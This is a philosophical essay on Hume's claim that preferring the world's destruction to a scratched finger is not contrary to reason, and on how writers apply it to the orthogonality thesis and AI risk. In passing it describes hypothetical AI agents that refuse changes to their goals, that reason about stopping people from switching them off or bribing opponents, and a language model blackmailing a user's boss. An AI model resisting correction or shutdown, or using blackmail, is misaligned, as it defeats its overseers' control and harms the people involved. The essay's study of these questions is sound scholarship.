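Hume claims that reason can't condemn the preference, while Yudkowsky claims that the preference doesn't make the agent worse at thinking. Hume could be right about this and Yudkowsky wrong. A headache is neither true nor false, so it can't be contrary to reason in Hume's sense, but it can make somebody bad at arithmetic. Hume remarks in Book 1 that a coward readily believes every report of danger. A man who dreads a scratch might similarly be too quick to believe that he is about to get one.

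On the narrow reading, the finger sentence doesn't support the restatement. The looser sense of "contrary to reason" partly supports it, because it allows that the man could have every fact right and still have this preference. The instrumentalist reading comes closest to supporting it. If the job of reason is to find the means to whatever a person wants, it can help him save his finger as well as the world. On the sceptical reading, he could still work out which actions would save his finger, since that is ordinary reasoning about causes, but reason would not require him to take any of them. Even the instrumentalist reading needs the further assumption that whatever does the reasoning in a mind works equally well for every end.

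Yudkowsky sees part of this difficulty. He writes that an agent has to choose which experiments to run and which questions to spend time on, and that this choice seems to need an ordering too. An agent might therefore think badly because it cared about the wrong things. The sentence that should answer this worry breaks off after "instrumental convergence thesis".

The main page answers this, though, with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will have reasons to pursue many of the same means. Everitt and colleagues give self-preservation and acquiring resources as examples, and Yudkowsky applies the idea to curiosity. A paperclip maximiser has no interest in electromagnetism for its own sake, but it will study the subject if doing so would lead to more paperclips and it understands this as well as we do. In the same way, an agent devoted to protecting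 one finger would have reasons to learn about claws, infections and how gloves are made.

Yudkowsky's other argument for the restatement is better than anything he could get from Hume's sentence. Suppose that aliens offered us a million dollars' worth of wealth for every paperclip. We could work out how to make a great many, and we would still make sure to eat in the meantime. Yudkowsky concludes that a machine that wanted paperclips could do the same reasoning without being paid. The weak form of his thesis is that, for any goal we could work out how to pursue for pay, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that the agent needn't be twisted, inefficient or specially complicated.

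The aliens could also offer you a galaxy for keeping one finger unscratched. You would wear gloves and avoid cats, and having this aim would not make it harder to think. But you would protect the finger to get a galaxy you wanted for your own reasons, so the example doesn't show that an agent could keep such an aim for its own sake after thinking hard about it. Yudkowsky accepts that the strong form would be false if a paperclip maximiser could keep its goal only because some defect stopped it from noticing how pointless the goal was.

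Some strange preferences seem to get in an agent's way. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) describes Hortense, the philosopher Sharon Street's version of Parfit's man who doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense knows she will want to cancel her Tuesday surgery, so she might hire thugs to carry her there, but her Tuesday self will remember every detail of the plan. Petersen thinks she keeps changing her final goals, which by Bostrom's own standards is a failure of instrumental reasoning. A steady preference for one's finger over the world wouldn't put anyone in conflict with himself like this, so Yudkowsky's restatement is more plausible for Hume's example than for Parfit's.

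### Joining two passages that Hume kept apart

Yudkowsky treats the finger sentence as one of Hume's "phrasings" of a single principle, then presents the is-ought passage as the modern way of putting it. In the *Treatise* the two belong to different arguments. Hume's point in the finger sentence is that preferences are not claims. Moral conclusions are claims, and the is-ought passage is about what premises could support them.

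A person can accept either claim and reject the other. Reid thought that some moral principles are self-evident. Someone who agrees with him need not derive any "ought" from an "is", since reason grasps the first "ought" directly, and can still call it contrary to reason to let the world end. Conversely, someone might think that "wrong" simply means "causing needless suffering", so that conclusions about wrongness follow from facts about suffering. But the man who prefers his finger might know all this, agree that his preference is wrong, and keep it without making any mistake.

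Hume's third example also can't be stated if "better" and "preferred" share one ordering, because the man at the television prefers what he knows is worse for him. Hume needs one ranking for what the man wants and another for what he thinks is good, and the finger sentence is only about the first. Yudkowsky does separate the two when he describes the paperclip maximiser. He says it need not be ignorant or mistaken about what is morally best, but doesn't act on it.

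Yudkowsky thinks his thesis conflicts with what he calls universalist moral internalism, the view that what is right must motivate anyone who understands it. A commenter on Arbital objects that the article is misleading about what philosophers usually mean by internalism. On the usual view, anyone who sincerely judges an act right is at least somewhat moved to do it. This is a claim about what moral judgment is, not about what every possible mind would feel. The commenter recalls that Hume was an internalist of this sort. That fits Hume's premise in Book 3 that morality moves people, and it is consistent with the finger sentence because he doesn't think every rational being must share our moral feelings.

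### Minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5

Yudkowsky asks whether his arguments prove too much. If they show that some possible mind wants only paperclips, they might also show that some equally capable mind believes that 2 + 2 = 5.

He concedes this for his simplest argument, that some minds must want paperclips because the range of possible minds is so vast. Some of them will also believe that 2 + 2 = 5, and we would still expect those minds to be weak or defective. A crude argument in Hume's spirit fails in the same way. When a mind judges curing cancer better than making paperclips, the argument goes, something inside it causes the judgment, and a differently built mind would judge differently. But something also causes people's judgments about sums, and a differently built mind could get those wrong. Yudkowsky says a sceptic would grant at most an "ultraweak" version of the thesis.

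His better version adds that "there is no tiny" ordering "among the quarks", so an agent can change how it ranks actions without spoiling its predictions about particles. He sees no clear parallel for arithmetic. This seems right, mainly because predicting anything much takes arithmetic. A machine that believed 2 + 2 = 5 would order the wrong amount of wire for its paperclips, but monstrous aims needn't cause any such mistake. The absence of rankings among the quarks can't be the whole reason, since the number four isn't found among them either.

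The essay *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* challenges this difference. It argues that a machine capable of taking over the world would have to know calculus and know that there can't be married bachelors. If the machine can discover truths like these, which aren't facts about the physical world, it could also discover moral truths. Yudkowsky can reply, as Bostrom does, that knowing moral truths need not change what the machine wants.

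Hume's argument for the finger sentence, not the is-ought passage, gives him a quicker reply to the arithmetical objection. Believing that 2 + 2 = 5 is contrary to reason in his strict sense because it is a false judgment, whereas preferring the end of the world is not a judgment. Anyone who accepts that passions represent nothing can therefore treat the two cases differently without mentioning quarks, but they still have to show that a mind free of error would also be capable.

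Yudkowsky's remaining arguments hold up better under his test. In one, Gandhi, who doesn't want people murdered, refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he can foresee the murders. A paperclip maximiser would refuse to make itself kinder for the same reason. The argument doesn't extend to beliefs, such as the belief that the sky is green. A sensible agent that thinks the sky is very probably green will check a sensor and revise its view, but no sensor reading would lead the maximiser to expect more paperclips if it stopped wanting them.

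Another commenter says that the thesis feels like claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers. The commenter gives the example of an agent with circular preferences, which we have reason to think couldn't be arbitrarily powerful. Someone replies in the same discussion that the argument would prove too much if it rested only on the size of the space of minds, but that the later arguments, such as the one about Gandhi, don't support circular preferences. According to this reply, the thesis survives if it covers only agents without circular preferences. Hume's test doesn't help draw this line, because it doesn't rule out circular preferences either.

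The article also reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks there is a significant chance that only some goals could stay stable in a powerful system that reflects on itself, and that human-friendly goals might not be among them. The orthogonality thesis would then fail, but in a way that would discourage anyone who hoped that intelligence brings kindness. This possibility depends on how people can train machines, which Hume's argument doesn't address.

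### Other uses of the sentence and its section

Moore and Gottlieb quote the finger sentence along with Hume's sentences about the stranger and the lesser good, and ask their students whether "this deal" is irrational. They pair the finger sentence with the comedian Mel Brooks's joke that tragedy is when he cuts his finger and comedy is when you fall into an open sewer and die. Unlike Yudkowsky, they treat the slave remark and the is-ought passage as separate texts and ask whether the two conflict. Their lecture is mostly about where morality comes from, but they also ask whether Hume's arguments matter for thinking about AI.

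The sentence also appears in You On AI's *David Hume vs Judea Pearl on AI*, an invented conversation between Hume and Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal reasoning. The fictional Hume concludes that a preference can be monstrous but not illogical, because it is neither true nor false. This is fair to the real Hume, but the fictional one also calls reason "purely instrumental", combining the narrow and instrumentalist readings without distinguishing them.

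Petersen describes what he calls "Hume's dilemma" about learning a final goal, citing the section of the *Treatise* that contains the finger sentence. If a paperclip maximiser changes its goal for a reason, the reason must appeal to some standard that paperclips failed to meet, and that standard was its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. The argument sounds more like Hume's remarks in the second *Enquiry* about the man who can't say why he hates pain than like anything in that section of the *Treatise*.

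Petersen thinks there is a way out, because most goals are too vague to fix in advance. A machine that wants the most paperclips has to decide whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long that could never hold paper. To decide, it would have to fit its aims and beliefs together into a coherent whole, which Petersen regards as reasoning about ends. Hume's man would face similar questions, such as whether a paper cut is a scratch and whether he would accept a surgeon's scratch that saved the finger. By answering them he would learn more exactly what he wants to protect, but it is hard to see why that alone would make him care about anyone else.

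## Hume against Kant in the dispute over what intelligent machines would value

Bostrom wanted a thesis that would hold even if Hume was wrong about reason and desire. Other writers think much about the future of AI depends on whether Hume was right. They usually contrast him with Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), the German philosopher who held that people can work out through reason what they ought to do, regardless of what they want.

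### Chalmers on the two philosophers

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers asks what would happen if intelligent machines built more intelligent ones, which then built still more intelligent ones. He notes that he has largely assumed that a machine's values are independent of its intelligence. On his reading, Hume held that a system could be as intelligent and rational as one likes and still have arbitrary values, while Kant held that some values are more rational than others.

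Suppose engineers build a machine that shares their values and wants its successors to share them. If Hume is right, no successor will find a reason to drop those values just by becoming more intelligent. If Kant is right, a later machine might decide that some of the engineers' values are irrational and give them up. Chalmers thinks that this would make it harder for people to control what later machines value, but that the machines might end up with better values than people gave them. Kant also thought that a fully rational being would be fully moral. Chalmers expects that if this is true and rationality grows with intelligence, an intelligence explosion will bring "a morality explosion".

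Chalmers sees several ways this could fail. A machine might be very intelligent without being rational in Kant's sense, especially if that sense already includes morality. Intelligence might also affect a machine's values without improving them. Chalmers sympathises more with Hume than with Kant but isn't certain about either.

Chalmers cites no particular passage, and Hume's words support only part of the view that Chalmers ascribes to him. Hume does think that no value is contrary to reason. But he traces people's values to feelings that nearly everyone shares, so he wouldn't call those values arbitrary.

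In a footnote, Chalmers describes what he calls a Humean architecture, a mind whose goals are independent of its reasoning about facts and about means. This turns the instrumentalist reading of Hume into a design for a machine. Chalmers thinks that such minds are possible, at least in limited systems, and that discussions of AI tend to assume them. He doubts that all AIs must have this design, that people have it, or that it is an effective way to build AI. These doubts don't threaten Hume's claim about the scratched finger, because he could be right that no preference is contrary to reason even if nobody ever built a mind that kept its goals and beliefs apart.

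### Whether learning more should change what a machine wants

According to *What might superintelligences value?*, a 2015 post on Oxford University Press's blog, popular debate about superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human one) "sides with Hume". The writer finds this reasonable at first. People might build such machines to make paperclips, fight wars, play the stock market, prove theorems or comfort the lonely, and it would be strange if they all came to want the same things. And Kant's view applies only to rational agents, while a short-sighted machine might be superb at achieving its goals without being one.

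The post then turns to people who want to build a reliably friendly machine. The writer argues that to look after us, it would have to understand from the inside what it is like to be in distress or have a goal thwarted. Such a machine would have to be a rational agent, and if Kant is right, the values of rational agents will converge.

The writer doesn't assume that intelligent machines will all come to be kind to people. Every rational agent wants knowledge, since knowledge helps with any goal, and a superintelligence that tried to understand the universe might discover a God or a cosmic purpose and give up its old aims to serve it. That God might not care about us at all. A machine built to be friendly could then decide that people don't matter, and we might be worse off than if we had never tried to make it friendly.

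Hume could accept more of this story than the writer suggests. He thought that new beliefs arouse new passions, so a person who came to believe in a God might well feel awe and live differently. But he would deny that a machine had reasoned badly if it learned of the cosmic purpose and went on making paperclips. His letter to Hutcheson shows that he also thought we could learn only from experience whether other rational beings share our sentiments. The danger described in the post depends on one discovery moving every mind in the same direction, and Hume would therefore see no reason to expect it.

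In a comment under the post, a reader called Joe objects to its account of both philosophers. According to the post, Humeans think that learning about the world may show you how to satisfy your desires but shouldn't change them. Joe replies with an example much like Williams's, in which someone stops wanting a glass of gin on learning that it is petrol. He is right about Hume, who says that we stop wanting a fruit when we learn it doesn't taste as good as we thought. The post's description fits only desires that don't rest on a belief, such as the wish to avoid pain.

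The difference affects how people should interpret a machine's behaviour. If a machine stopped planting eucalyptus trees on learning that they wouldn't clean the air, its owners might think the discovery had changed its values, but it would still want clean air.

Joe also objects that Kant's basic moral principle is purely formal and doesn't direct anyone towards a particular goal. He adds that for Kant a person shows the most moral worth by doing right while still wanting to do wrong. If he is right, Kant's rational machines needn't come to want the same things. One might love paperclips and another chess, but both would refuse to kill anyone for them. Their refusal would be enough to keep people safe, since the danger comes from what the machines do.

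### Petersen's argument from copies and successors

Petersen also thinks that reasoning could lead a machine to care about people, but he tries to show this from assumptions that Bostrom accepts. He sets aside Korsgaard's more ambitious Kantian view that anyone who acts on a consistent policy is thereby ethical. Against it he cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. A man who prefers the world's destruction to a scratched finger, as in Hume's example, could be just as coherent.

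Petersen builds on his point that a machine with a complicated goal would have to work out what the goal is by making its aims and beliefs fit together. He focuses on the machine's beliefs about what it is. Software can copy itself, split in two or take over another program's memories. A machine planning far ahead would find no sharp distinction between a later version of itself and a separate descendant that carries on its work, and would care about both because they serve the same goal.

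Petersen then applies the same reasoning to the past. If a machine's descendants are continuing its project, the machine is continuing the project of those who came before it, including its human designers. To find out what its goal is, it would ask what they wanted. It would see that people want paperclips for holding paper, and that paperclips are no use once nobody is left to use them.

Petersen considers a mad designer who wants to turn everyone into paperclips to take revenge on her first boss, who ran an office supply store. The machine would notice that she too inherited her aims from other people. While still working out its own goal, it would find no clear boundary between her project and anyone else's, so it would end up trying to fit everybody's goals together. He thinks this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

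The step from descendants to ancestors is the weakest. A girl whose parents brought her up to run the family bakery can understand exactly what they hoped for and still become a sailor. Their hopes explain how she came to be who she is, but they determine what she should do only if she wants to be faithful to them. Similarly, Hume can explain a machine's faithfulness to its designers by its desire to be faithful, and it isn't clear that coherence requires a machine without that desire to acquire it. Petersen could reply that a machine with only a vague instruction has little to go on except what its designers meant. This reply has some force, but less as the machine's own aims become more definite.

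Petersen rejects Hume's view of reason because he thinks reasoning can settle an agent's final goal as well as the means to it. But he doesn't show that a monstrous preference must be contrary to reason, and he admits that his argument may not cover simple goals. Engineers might specify a paperclip exactly, down to the alloy and the dimensions, and a machine that wanted as many of those as possible would have nothing left to work out about its goal. An engineer could probably specify an unscratched finger just as exactly. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, and he agrees with Bostrom that people should be very careful.

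### Whether "intelligence" changes its meaning

A different criticism concerns the word "intelligence", which Bostrom chose because it claims less than "rationality". Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out the usual argument that AI could end human existence as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
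2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the full range of human abilities extended much further. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving whatever goals an agent already has. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow.

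Someone could try to keep to the instrumental meaning of "intelligence" throughout. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go better than any person, has great instrumental skill but endangers nobody, because it deals only with the board. Müller and Cannon imagine a successor that can also think about the world outside the game, as it would have to do to become dangerous. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. They don't expect it to realise that winning by better play is more honourable than bribery, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this division arbitrary, because they see no reason why a machine that can think about bribing its opponent couldn't also consider whether winning is worth it.

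They think that using the general meaning throughout makes line 2 doubtful, because a machine with all our abilities and more should be able to reconsider its goals, as people do.

They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out his orders, and general intelligence to a general, who may see that she should lose a battle in order to win the war. This doesn't quite illustrate their point, because the general is still choosing a means of winning. She would be reflecting on her goal if she asked whether the war was worth winning. Hume would expect her to answer by comparing victory with other things she cared about, such as the lives of her soldiers. He can therefore agree that people reflect on their goals without agreeing that reason alone can show a goal to be mistaken.

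Müller and Cannon bring in Hume when they consider a repair to the argument, in which the machine sees that its goals are wrong but is not moved to change them. They note that Kant expected greater rationality to bring both better moral insight and a better motive to act on it, and that Hume denied this. They accept the repair as possible but ask whether moral insight can exist without moral motivation, and whether a machine without motivation would be dangerous. The second question applies only to a machine with no motives at all, whereas Hume's man has a very strong motive to protect his finger, even if he has no moral one.

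The other repair they consider is to say that reflection on goals is impossible because any goal is as good as any other. They say that people then couldn't even discuss whether human extinction would be bad. Their options don't include Hume's own position, that people can condemn a preference from a shared point of view even though it isn't contrary to reason.

They mainly object that "intelligence" in line 1 covers more than Hume's "reason". They can accept everything he says about a faculty that only finds out facts and works out means to ends. But when they treat reflection on goals as part of intelligence, they assume something he disputes.

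### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström replies to Müller and Cannon in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that both premises need only instrumental intelligence, since he can't think of any kind of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. He doesn't mention Hume, but his position is close to the instrumentalist reading.

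He grants that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could reflect on its final goal and wonder whether to preserve ecosystems instead. But like Yudkowsky's maximiser, it would judge the change by how many paperclips would result, so it would nearly always keep its goal.

His exception is a case in which a more powerful AI orders the maximiser to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser refuses, the other AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. The other AI promises to build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise, if the maximiser agrees. The maximiser rewrites its goal at once because doing so will lead to more paperclips.

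Häggström also explains why the Go machine might never conclude that killing all humans has "negative utility". The machine can consider the claim, but to it "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go. If killing everyone would not reduce its wins, the claim is false, and the machine rejects it as any intelligent agent would reject the claim that the moon is made of green cheese.

Hume would put this differently, because he thinks a desire is not a claim and can't make other people's moral claims false. The machine could agree that a massacre is bad and still prefer it. Häggström comes closer to Hume's view with another version of the claim, that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments more often. The machine accepts that this is true but answers that it cares about Go, not the Ten Commandments.

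Patrik Lindenfors, an evolutionary biologist, asked Häggström why the maximiser couldn't simply see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström replied, in line with what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma, that a machine that switched for that reason would never really have had paperclips as its goal. He later admitted that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what he is defending. Modern Humeans risk the same circularity. Whenever reasoning seems to have changed what someone ultimately wants, they can say that the person wanted something else all along, and it is hard to see what could count against their view.

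Häggström thinks the argument could still fail if three controversial claims are all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that discovering them compels the agent to act on them. Hume attacked the third when he said that knowing virtue is one thing and conforming the will to it another. Häggström doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out, so he concludes that this possibility lowers the risk without removing it.

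Even if all three claims were true, people might not be safe. Häggström recalls Bostrom's point in *Superintelligence* that if the true morality consisted in maximising pleasure, a machine that obeyed it would have strong reasons to turn human beings into matter that produces more pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best. So proving Hume wrong about reason would not be enough to show that intelligent machines would be safe.

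### Values that come from the way a mind forms

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states a modest version of the orthogonality thesis, in which training a machine to be very good at choosing means to its ends doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal. Someone could accept this and still expect machines built by present methods to share many human values.

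Heylighen (2026) defends that expectation in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He thinks that stories about paperclip maximisers assume an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values that doesn't exist in living things. He argues that knowledge and values evolved together because both helped organisms to survive. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, for example, its sense of taste identifies and evaluates the berry in a single step.

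Much of this is compatible with Hume, who thinks people are born with certain instincts and their passions affect what they believe. Heylighen conflicts with him on one detail by saying that an unpleasant taste is also an implicit prediction that the food will make the animal ill. If so, an aversion to a bitter but harmless leaf is false, and therefore contrary to reason even by Hume's definition. Hume would say that only the expectation of illness was mistaken. Even if Heylighen is right about taste, a man's dread of a scratch might correctly predict a scratch and nothing more, and so not be contrary to reason.

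Heylighen's main argument is that an organism uses its values to decide what is worth attending to, and that without them it would have too much to compute. He estimates that a game of chess with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30<sup>60</sup> possible sequences, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, more than the number of particles in the universe. A machine that judged every possible step only by its effect on the final number of paperclips would never finish. Heylighen concludes that no single-minded maximiser could be flexible enough to overpower humanity.

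This is a good argument against a machine that tries to check everything, but a weaker one against a machine that uses rules of thumb, as chess programs do. Such a machine needs some way of deciding what is relevant, though relevance to paperclips might be enough. A man who cared only about his finger would notice thorns, cats and broken glass before anything else in a room, which would help him protect the finger.

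Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn what is relevant from vast amounts of human writing. Heylighen gives the example of a model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is". It will very probably continue with something like "morally wrong", and practically never with "a type of motor sport". He infers that a model learns people's values along with their knowledge, so the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to it. Asked for the best way to make paperclips, it would not propose using human flesh.

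The example shows that the model can predict what people would write. Hume would ask whether anything in the model functions as a passion, since someone can know exactly what people condemn without condemning it. Heylighen can reply that he defines values as systematic preferences, so a model that reliably chooses humane answers has humane values whether or not it feels anything. But he also allows that a model might try to save its user's job by finding incriminating evidence about the user's boss and using it for blackmail, and he relies on further training to prevent this. If a model could resort to blackmail in this way, it could learn from human writing that blackmail is wrong and still use it to achieve its user's goal.

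Heylighen claims that nobody will build a highly intelligent machine that wants only paperclips. He doesn't say that wanting only paperclips would be an error of reason, so Hume's argument about the scratched finger doesn't bear on his prediction.
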